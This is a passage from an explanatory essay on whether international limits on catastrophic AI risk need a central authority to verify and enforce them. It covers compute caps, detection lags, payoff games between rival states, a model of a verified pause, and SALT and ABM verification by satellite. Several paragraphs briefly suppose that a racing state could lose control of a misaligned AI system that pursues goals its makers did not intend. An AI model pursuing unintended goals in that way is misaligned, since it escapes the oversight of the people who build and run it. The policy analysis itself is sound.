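# Do limits on catastrophic AI risk need a central authority to verify and enforce them?

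## What would be verified and enforced, and what a central authority could mean

Companies, campaigners and researchers have proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent catastrophe, meaning mass-casualty harm or the loss of human control over AI systems. These limits might cap the size of new AI models, forbid certain uses, or pause the most advanced work. As in arms control, a state will keep to any such limit only if it has some assurance that its rivals do too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a short story about the future in which stopping would be ideal, but the American and Chinese governments each worry that the other will race ahead. By 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), states had agreed mostly on definitions of the risks and on voluntary standards.

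One well-known proposal is a world inspectorate. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, cofounders of the AI company OpenAI, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to oversee "superintelligence", and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick (2024) reported in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that the search for a single institution had faded and that many people now expected a patchwork of institutions. Whether a patchwork could maintain a limit on catastrophic risk depends on what would need checking and what powers a central body would have.

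### The compute cap as an example

Researchers measure the size of an AI training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. A compute cap limits that total, or the computing power gathered in one facility.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that states agreed on a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for any one model. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40 per cent of that out of it in practice. The time a run takes is

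T = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of one chip and u the share of that speed in use. With 100,000 chips the run reaches the ceiling after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes 289 days. So a ceiling on hardware can support a ceiling on FLOP. A rule that no facility may hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (AI chips of any make with the same performance as that many H100s) does not make the forbidden run impossible, but it stretches the run over more than nine months. A detection lag of six weeks, counted from the start of the violation to its discovery, would come too late in the 100,000-chip case and in good time in the other.

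Such proposals usually target compute because chips and data centres can be counted. Klein and Patrick estimate that the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90 per cent of specialised AI chips, and they expect limits on chips to be easier to enforce than limits on models or algorithms. Data centres are concentrated too. Two countries account for half of the largest ones, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations advisory body on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison with the treaty against chemical weapons, which controls the ingredients of a weapon as well as the weapon itself.

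Limits on what models can do, the obvious alternative, are much harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that tests of an AI model can reveal that it has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

Compute is a proxy that misses a good deal. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed cap loosens unless somebody keeps lowering it. If the requirement halved every year, a run at the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would after three years produce what once took 8 × 10²⁶. Outsiders can also train a released model further at a small fraction of the original cost. A cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model its owner runs, or for what, which is one reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers deployment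 as well as development, and rules on models, data and code. Some hardware is also hard for regulators to see. They can watch money through banks and rented computing through cloud providers, but a firm or ministry that runs its own machines uses no intermediary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises this objection to the analogy with finance.

### Watching, judging, responding and punishing

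If satellite pictures show a new data centre, big enough for 100,000 chips, in a country that has accepted the ceiling, four jobs follow. The same people need not do them all.

Verification consists of watching and judging compliance. Watching means collecting evidence, such as more pictures, electricity use, records of chip sales, and perhaps a visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies over 20 mechanisms, including sensors attached to the chips, and warns that a regime is only as robust as its weakest part. Judging compliance means deciding what the evidence shows. Chips that run at full load for a month may be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and a state under suspicion will always have an innocent explanation.

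Responding to incidents is a separate job from enforcing rules, because an AI system can do harm without anyone having broken a rule and the harm may already be under way. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review of 49 proposals for new bodies, treats emergency response and the enforcement of restrictions as different institutional models. One of its examples of early warning is the 1986 convention under which states notify each other of nuclear accidents. The two jobs can also conflict, because responders need a frank call within hours and a laboratory that expects a penalty has a reason to delay.

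Enforcement includes punishing a violation after the fact and making it impossible to continue, for example by cutting off the supply of chips or, at the extreme, using force. Existing bodies often stop short of enforcement. The IAEA's inspectors monitor compliance and its Board of Governors can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the regime has no means of enforcement beyond the Council, where any permanent member can veto action against a friendly state. The United Nations report's list of what a future AI agency might do is similarly limited. It includes monitoring, verifying compliance, investigating incidents and coordinating emergency responses, but the closest it comes to punishment is "coordinating accountability".

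### A scale of institutions

Because the jobs can be split, "central authority" can mean several things. The scale below runs from the least central arrangement to the most.

| Arrangement | Who watches | Who judges | Who punishes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No common body | Each state | Each state | Each state | A treaty that rests on reciprocity alone |
| Joint commission of the parties | Each state | The parties, where they can agree | Each state | Open Skies Consultative Commission |
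| Inspectorate without penalties | International staff | The body's governing board | Other states or the Security Council | IAEA |
| Inspectorate with binding judgement and penalties | International staff | The body | The body | Proposed AI agencies |
| International monopoly on development | The body | The body | The body | Baruch Plan of 1946 for atomic energy |

In the top two rows, states rely on their own satellites, seismographs and signals intelligence (national technical means) or on visits by each side's officials to the other's sites (reciprocal inspection). The third row is the first with a central authority in any useful sense. Incident response has no column because any of these arrangements could include it, or it could exist outside all of them.

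The more ambitious AI proposals fall in the fourth row. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The Institute for Law & AI records proposals for a global watchdog with legal power to intercept and halt unlawful projects, and for an agency that the Security Council could back with force in extreme cases. That agency would rely on the Security Council for its penalties, so on a strict reading it belongs in the third row. The monopoly in the bottom row would go further and reserve dangerous development for a single international project.

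### Arguments for and against centralisation

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) weighs the choice for AI most fully, using the record of other international regimes. It defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The table measures something slightly different, because a body can be central in the range of subjects it covers or in the powers it holds. The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of world trade but sends no inspectors into factories, while the IAEA covers one technology and does send inspectors.

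One argument for centralisation is that a central body can have more political power. The WTO is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no such central body, and they have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged replacing older chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Centralisation could also be more efficient, since parallel bodies duplicate secretariats and compete for the same scarce experts. It could also widen participation, because poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to send people to every forum.

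However, central institutions are slow to build. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of tariff talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26 per cent cut, while in the round that opened in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. (The later round also covered much besides tariffs, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the number of parties.) Central institutions are also brittle. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails in public it may discredit better attempts or survive as an obstacle to them. Cihon and colleagues concede that powerful actors can also capture a patchwork of institutions, because they have the resources to take part in all of them, and that good design can reduce brittleness.

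Their remaining objection is that an agreement seldom has both many members and demanding rules. Negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. On this argument, a central AI body will probably have to restrict its membership to impose demanding rules. This trade-off may be milder for a compute cap than for AI in general, because only states with large data centres or chip industries must join, and few states currently have them. But these states are also, as the authors observe, among the most averse to regulation in this area.

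Separate institutions allow forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to whichever body suits one best. This let rich countries move intellectual property from a UN trade body to a more favourable venue and eventually to the WTO, over the protests of developing states, but it also let campaigners against landmines leave a stalled negotiation and obtain a ban elsewhere. Policy coordination is easier within a single authority, though separate bodies sometimes organise themselves, as the scattered trade agreements that grew into the WTO did over decades.

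Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and that in the meantime someone should monitor whether existing bodies are filling the gaps. Their evidence is more about making rules than checking compliance. It comes mostly from trade, the environment, health and labour, and it covers weapons negotiations but not weapons inspections. They also suspect that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would complicate the dispute without settling it.

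### The forecast of a regime complex

Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, focus more on which design will emerge than on which is best. They expect a regime complex, a loose set of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities.

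They see advantages in this. Different bodies can pursue different goals at once, membership can vary with the subject, and work can begin before anyone ratifies a treaty. They also list drawbacks. The arrangement can leave gaps and duplicate work, nobody holds governments to account, and rivals such as the United States and China can more easily set up competing bodies.

Their complex would have four functions: scientific understanding, common standards, the sharing of benefits, and collective security. They call agreement on security the most difficult hurdle. They expect states to begin with codes of conduct, confidence-building measures such as hotlines and exchanges of information, and voluntary export controls. They think an IAEA for AI would be a poor fit, since a nuclear weapon needs scarce materials and a large programme that is hard to conceal, whereas AI technologies spread easily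 "except for the most advanced chips". A compute cap would regulate exactly those chips, so the contrast with nuclear weapons is weaker for a cap than for AI as a whole.

Others also prefer many bodies. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) propose strengthening the existing, weak regime complex as the most desirable and realistic path. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) favours rules sector by sector, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most analyses of the IAEA model stress its limits. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go furthest, in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They call consolidation premature and compare good governance to the internet, which reroutes traffic when a path fails. They expect some efforts to succeed and others to fail, and they consider this useful experimentation.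 Their approach is attractive for developing testing standards, but harder to accept for a limit that a single undetected violation could defeat.

### Hard security and soft coordination

That unease suggests a division of labour. On this view, "hard" security matters need a strong central body, because a state may not recover if another cheats, while loose forums can handle "soft" coordination on standards, research and information. The ten cases that follow test this claim.

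It is hard to find anyone who has published the claim in that form. The nearest wording is in the United Nations report. For now, the report recommends a small AI office, serving as a node in a "soft coordination architecture" that links governments, companies and universities, rather than an international agency. If the risks become more serious and more concentrated, it says, states might have to consider "a more robust international institution with monitoring, reporting, verification, and enforcement powers". The case for such an institution would then depend on how severe the risk is, whether or not AI counts as a security issue. The report also raises the concern that a response that waits for the threat to appear may come too late.

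Other papers make only part of this claim. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes under "Hard Law, Hard Verification" and calls them the strongest precedents for AI rules that need inspections and enforceable commitments. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) borrows the distinction in international relations between high politics, which concerns national survival, and low politics, which concerns commerce and technical cooperation. Max predicts that safety protocols may advance through low politics while states develop their strategic systems in secrecy and distrust. This prediction about where cooperation will survive does not show that a central body would produce cooperation where it is missing.

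"Hard" can therefore mean at least three things in this literature: that a subject touches national survival, that an obligation is legally binding, or that verification relies on intrusive inspection. The claim is that the first of these requires something further, a central authority. An agreement between rivals that was binding and closely inspected but had no international staff would count against this claim, as would a loose network that imposed real penalties. The United Nations report already credits the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that no treaty created, with making non-compliance costly.

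## Which game the states are playing, and what enforcement it needs

The claim that hard security needs a central authority assumes that a state gains by cheating while its rivals keep to the limit. Whether it gains depends on how it ranks four outcomes. In the example used here, two states each choose between restraint (keeping to a compute cap) and racing. A state's payoff is R if both restrain and P if both race. It is T, the temptation, if the state races while the other restrains, and S, the sucker's payoff, if it restrains while the other races. The enforcement a limit needs depends heavily on the order of these payoffs. The values below are illustrative.

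### Coordination and assurance

An agreement on a common standard hardly needs enforcing. For example, two governments under a compute cap might have to pick a unit for reporting their hardware. Each cell lists the row state's payoff first.

| | Other reports in H100-equivalents | Other reports in megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports in H100-equivalents | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Reports in megawatts | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

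Once both states use the same unit, neither gains by switching. This is a pure coordination problem, which a forum can solve by publishing a standard, without inspectors or penalties. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) counts air traffic control guidelines among the very few international agreements that may largely enforce themselves.

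In an assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best but fears being the only one to stop. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the payoffs are:

| | Other restrains | Other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability q, restraint gives it 4q on average and racing gives it 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint pays when

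4q ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q), that is, when q ≥ 2/3.

A state that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to hold back will race, although it would rather not. If satellite pictures of the rival's data centres raise that estimate to 80 per cent, the state will stop without being threatened. Information alone can be enough here, whether it comes from national technical means or an inspectorate, so long as both states believe it.

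The worse it is to restrain alone, the more information a state needs to be confident enough that its rival is restraining too. The probability it must assign to the rival's restraint is at least (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)), where S is the payoff from restraining alone. If S falls from 0 to −10, because a state that restrains alone would be at its rival's mercy, this threshold rises from 67 to 92 per cent, which is a lot of confidence to have when the rival could be running a secret programme.

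### The prisoner's dilemma and the detection lag

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is higher than R. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | Other restrains | Other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 1 rather than 0 if the other races). Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by cheating.

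Repetition can help. Let the states face this choice every month, and let each of them restrain until it discovers a violation and then race for ever. A cheater collects T for k months, where k is the detection lag, and P in every month after that. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. Steady restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + Pδᵏ/(1 − δ).

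Restraint holds if it is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a lag of one month, δ must be at least 0.5, and with a lag of six months, at least about 0.89. Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, and it involves no outside body. One of his examples is that rivals tolerate each other's spy satellites, because a state that shot one down would expect to lose its own. Another is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Each superpower could easily tell whether the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and could respond with its own tests.

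These discount factors are less demanding than they look. A government with a monthly factor of 0.89 values a payoff one year away at about a quarter of what it would be worth today, and most governments probably care more about next year than that. A government that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would keep to the cap even if detection took 13 years. If nothing else mattered, quite sloppy verification would be enough for a compute cap.

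### Cheating that wins before discovery

The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate once it finds out. A secret AI programme might instead win so large a lead that the other state could neither catch up nor make the cheater pay. Let d be the probability that this happens before discovery, and let the cheater then enjoy T permanently. The condition becomes

(1 − d)δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

With d = 0.3 and a lag of six months, the discount factor must be about 0.95. If d is above 0.5, even a government that values the distant future as highly as the present does better by cheating. Fearon notes the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that takes power can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

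The size of d is hard to estimate for frontier AI. A state with nuclear weapons would still have some means of retaliating against a rival with much better AI, so falling behind would not leave it helpless. But if a decisive lead is possible, the detection lag has to be shorter than the time needed to gain one. A treaty can shorten the lag through closer monitoring, or lengthen the time needed to gain a lead by capping the hardware in each facility, which slows a forbidden training run.

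### Penalties, and who pays for them

States can also threaten something other than a resumed race, such as trade sanctions or a cut in chip supplies. Say that a violation gains a state g if nobody detects it. With probability p inspectors do detect it, and the state then loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay if pF ≥ (1 − p)g, so the penalty that deters is

F ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

For g = 10, the penalty must be at least 10 if inspectors catch half of all violations and at least 90 if they catch a tenth. If the violator keeps its gain after discovery, the minimum penalty rises to g/p, which is 20 and 100 for the same two detection rates. Violators of a compute cap would probably keep their gain, because they can copy and hide a trained model's files.

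F also has a practical limit, because a state will have trouble convincing others that it would wreck its own economy to punish a breach. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on detection, and an inspectorate with no power to punish can be valuable if someone else will impose the penalty.

With two parties, it is obvious who must enforce the agreement, but with many, each would rather leave enforcement to the others. Suppose that forcing a violator to comply brings a total benefit of 12 to the states it has wronged, and that the state that does the enforcing loses 3. A single victim would act, since it would gain 12 and lose only 3. Ten equal victims would gain 1.2 each, so none would act alone, even though the group would gain 9 overall if one did.

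Retaliation in kind also works badly in a large group. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes Ronald Mitchell, a scholar of environmental treaties, as observing that a state cannot target its own non-compliance at the violator alone. If one of twenty members trained a forbidden model and a second responded by training another, the other eighteen would face two dangerous models.

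Several things can prevent free-riding on enforcement. One member may be so large that it gains from punishing a violator even if it acts alone. The treaty may require every member to help punish violations, and treat refusal as a further violation. Or the parties may choose a penalty that does them little harm, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions on outsiders. A central authority with the power to order penalties could stop members from waiting for one another to act, but they would still have to withhold the chips and bear the losses. Free-riding should also be less of a problem for a compute cap than for most global agreements, because few states have large data centres.

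### Inspections that reveal too much

Raising the probability of detection can also make the inspected state less secure. For example, an inspector who confirms a missile's location also learns where to aim an attack on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Coe and Vaynman's (2020) argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten security.

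As a result, there may be no level of inspection that both deters cheating and is acceptable to the states. If mutual restraint is worth 6 to a state, and the lightest inspection that would deter cheating exposes secrets worth 8, the state will refuse, even though both sides would like the limit and neither intends to break it. Fearon describes the Soviet position on arms control similarly. Soviet leaders did not trust American promises that inspectors would not spy, and Nikita Khrushchev told the diplomat Averell Harriman that "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

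The difficulty could be worse for AI than for missiles. Training records that show how many operations a run used may also show how the developer achieved its results, and a rival can copy a method more easily than a missile. This is some reason to prefer an inspectorate to reciprocal inspection. International staff could see the records and report only whether the run was under the cap, whereas a rival's officials would take what they saw back to their government. But the inspected state would have to trust the international staff, who are also nationals of particular states. Satellites or electricity records avoid most of the problem where they are good enough to verify compliance.

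### Bargaining over the terms

Fearon thinks almost any attempt at cooperation involves two problems in sequence, so it is a mistake to ask which of these simple games the states are playing. The states must first bargain over which agreement to have, and then they face the temptation to break it. In bargaining over a compute cap, the leading state might want to freeze each state's compute at its present level, while the state behind it might want equal allowances. They could fail to agree even if both preferred either deal to a race.

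In his model, two states choose between two possible deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out, hoping the other will concede, and both bear the costs of non-cooperation while they wait. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, and if a violation is detected, they race forever. Caring about the future makes the agreement easier to enforce, as before, but it also makes each state's preferred deal worth more to it, so the states hold out longer.

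In one of Fearon's examples, winning the dispute is worth about 20 per cent more than conceding, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the model's slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount by only 5 per cent, the same formula gives 39 per cent. Fearon cautions that this result depends on there being only two feasible deals, and that states able to split the difference may settle sooner.

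Fearon applies the idea to the early Cold War. American officials in the 1950s said, correctly, that they could not verify arms limits without inspections, but Fearon argues that verification was not the main obstacle. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. On Fearon's reading, Dulles was holding out for better terms. Satellites later made missile limits verifiable, and the hard questions in the SALT talks were which missiles to count and how high to set the limits.

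An inspectorate does not help settle a dispute of this kind, and a permanent institution may make it worse. Fearon observes that the more durable a regime looks, the more reason states have to fight over its terms, because they will live with them for longer. On this view, a short, renewable cap would be easier to agree on than a permanent authority, though the states would have to bargain again at each renewal.

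His model also implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce a deal. The lack of serious talks on an AI limit may therefore reflect doubts about verification as much as a lack of interest in restraint.

### Whether compliance needs penalties at all

Most states keep most of their treaties, and many treaties have no serious penalties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) build on this by assuming that states generally tend to comply. They admit that nobody can prove either this or the opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them.

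Chayes and Chayes give several reasons for their assumption. Officials don't have time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty, so they follow the rule. Bureaucracies also work by rules, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. And negotiators will already have shaped the treaty to fit their governments' interests. When states do fall short, it is often for reasons other than deliberate cheating, such as an ambiguous text or a lack of administrative capacity. They regard military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, and argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance.

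Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but dispute what Chayes and Chayes infer from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to sign those they can keep, so compliance can be high because the treaties require little. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a violator must lose at least as much from punishment as it gained by cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer punishment, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The political scientist Dai reports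 that Downs and colleagues also give evidence from arms control. Some American-Soviet agreements had no formal enforcement provisions, but the expectation that a dramatic violation might be punished played an important role in compliance.

For a compute cap, the argument of Downs and colleagues seems stronger. Every state would comply with a cap set above anything that a developer plans to train, but this would not show whether states will obey a cap that constrains them. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that the members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The idea of an acceptable level of compliance is also less reassuring when a single violation could be catastrophic.

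But the two sides are closer on monitoring than on penalties. Chayes and Chayes think a high probability of discovery would deter deliberate cheats with or without sanctions. The penalty formula supports this if discovery takes away the gain, because the required penalty then falls towards zero as p approaches 1.

### A pause that becomes harder to police

Gan combines several of these elements in a model of an AI pause. The model was prompted by Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified five-year pause by the United States and China. A leader and a follower that starts six months behind both stop improving their systems but continue safety research. The follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader's work. Diffusion diminishes as the gap closes, so a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch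 a leader that had stopped, and the leader would have that long to find out and respond.

The time shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies, because installed computing power keeps growing (Gan assumes it doubles every six months) and a state that starts cheating later has more hardware. In Gan's example, the payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Monitors discover a continuing violation at a constant rate of m findings per month, so the probability that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other state restarts and both race.

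A state gains nothing by cheating if the probability of discovery within the window is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as in the repeated dilemma. Here it is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Cost of monitoring to each state |
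| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the states can no longer sustain the agreement voluntarily. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain the agreement through month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, they cannot start it. At the original monitoring cost, a binding and verified commitment to equal safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. The agreement is harder to sustain when the states are nearly equal. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

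Only the rival punishes in this model, so the case for a central authority would have to be that it monitors more cheaply or more quickly. Speed is important because a one-month delay between a finding and the response moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to 10.9. An inspectorate might cause a delay that long if its governing board had to meet and vote before anyone could act.

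The dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also an assumption. That cost covers only resources, so the exposure of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman would add to it. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that observes a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start still reaches the most advanced level first.

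The agreement also gives little protection against a government that miscalculates, because it works in the model only as long as neither government wants to cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both states spent the whole 1.5 at the start of the pause, it would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time.

### Which game frontier AI is

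Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, while *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues for one at length. The paper lists five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, a worse result for everyone if all defect than if all cooperate, and serious obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan finds all five in AI development and concludes that coordination is structurally harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Dasdan's reasons include low barriers to entry, the overlap of civilian and military uses, and the impossibility of verification.

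This preliminary paper has some weaknesses as a guide to compute caps. Barriers to entry are not low for a training run that needs 100,000 chips, and researchers have proposed many ways to verify such runs. Dasdan's main recent evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons governance. But the behavior of enemies at war is a poor test of whether rivals at peace could keep an agreed limit.

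It may also be wrong to look for a single game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match AI risks to six standard games, and it matched the risks involving several actors to about three games each on average. This is weak evidence because the instructions encouraged multiple matches, but it is consistent with Fearon's complaint that most of the work is deciding what the states' preferences are.

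The main argument against the dilemma is that a state that races may lose control of its own AI system through misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. If that is likely enough, T is no longer attractive, and restraint is in the state's own interest. Gan's payoff formulas show how likely it would have to be. The table keeps Gan's other numbers, including a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint, and assumes that racing carries the same risk whether one state races or both do.

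| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| 80% | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Restraint is best whatever the other does |

The dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk reaches 34 per cent, and restraint becomes the best choice in all circumstances at 70 per cent. These thresholds depend heavily on the value of strategic control, which Gan sets at four times that of survival without it. If the two were worth the same, restraint would be the better choice even if racing were no more dangerous, because the gain from winning would not cover the cost of development. So people who disagree about which game states are playing may be disagreeing about the probability of losing control, or about how much a state would gain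 from winning.

The misalignment argument applies only to the risk a state faces from its own systems, so it gives no reason to forgo an AI weapon that works as intended. It is also weaker for small violations, since a training run slightly over the cap might add very little risk and still bring some advantage.

Governments' beliefs about the risk matter more than its actual size, and those beliefs may differ. If one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent and its rival puts it at 20, the first will hold back whatever its rival does, and the second will race. The cautious government can't credibly threaten to race in return, because it thinks racing would make matters worse. Gan finds a version of this problem when the simulation's own high risks replace the milder ones in the example. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so cooperation isn't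 sustainable until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

A shared scientific assessment, which a loose forum could produce, might therefore do more for a catastrophic-risk limit than a larger penalty. Until governments have such an assessment, a cautious negotiator will want a treaty strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma, because it would also hold in an assurance game. But the extra inspections that treaty needs would expose secrets and cost money, and insisting on them could prevent an agreement that satellite pictures alone would have been enough to verify.

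## SALT and the ABM Treaty: limits checked by satellite

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The agreements limited their nuclear forces but included no right of inspection. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites and listening posts, and a joint commission discussed anything that looked suspicious.

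The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against ballistic missiles. Without such defences, neither country could hope to strike first and survive the retaliation. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), usually called SALT I, limited offensive weapons for five years. It stopped both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, and it capped modern missile submarines at 44 for the United States and 62 for the Soviet Union.

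### Choosing limits that a satellite could count

The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. A missile can be hidden in a warehouse, but the silo that launches it is large and fixed in place. Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the joint commission, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers in about 1966, because national technical means could monitor launchers more easily. He also said that the Soviets treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. Letting satellites count silos required them to give up much less secrecy than admitting inspectors would have.

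However, launchers were only a proxy for destructive power. SALT I set no limit on the number of warheads a missile could carry. The United States dropped its proposal to ban mobile launchers to conclude the agreement, and said only that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", and the American delegation announced its own definition on the last day of the talks. The Soviet Union therefore broke no rule when it deployed the SS-19, which was larger than its earlier light missiles. A compute cap would have similar gaps because it also relies on a proxy.

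The ABM Treaty used geography in a similar way. A large radar can warn of an attack, which both sides wanted to permit, or guide interceptors, which they wanted to restrict. Satellite photographs show where a radar stands and which way it faces, but not what it is for. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.

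Both agreements also protected the satellites. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede verification through deliberate concealment. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting such monitoring. The ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction and overhaul practices, so the parties could still argue about which roofs and covers counted as concealment. The American delegation stated for the record that it was particularly concerned about the places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

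### What the commission could settle

The joint commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, had no international staff. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commissioners met in private, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A dissatisfied government could withdraw from either agreement on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and the United States left the ABM Treaty this way in 2002.

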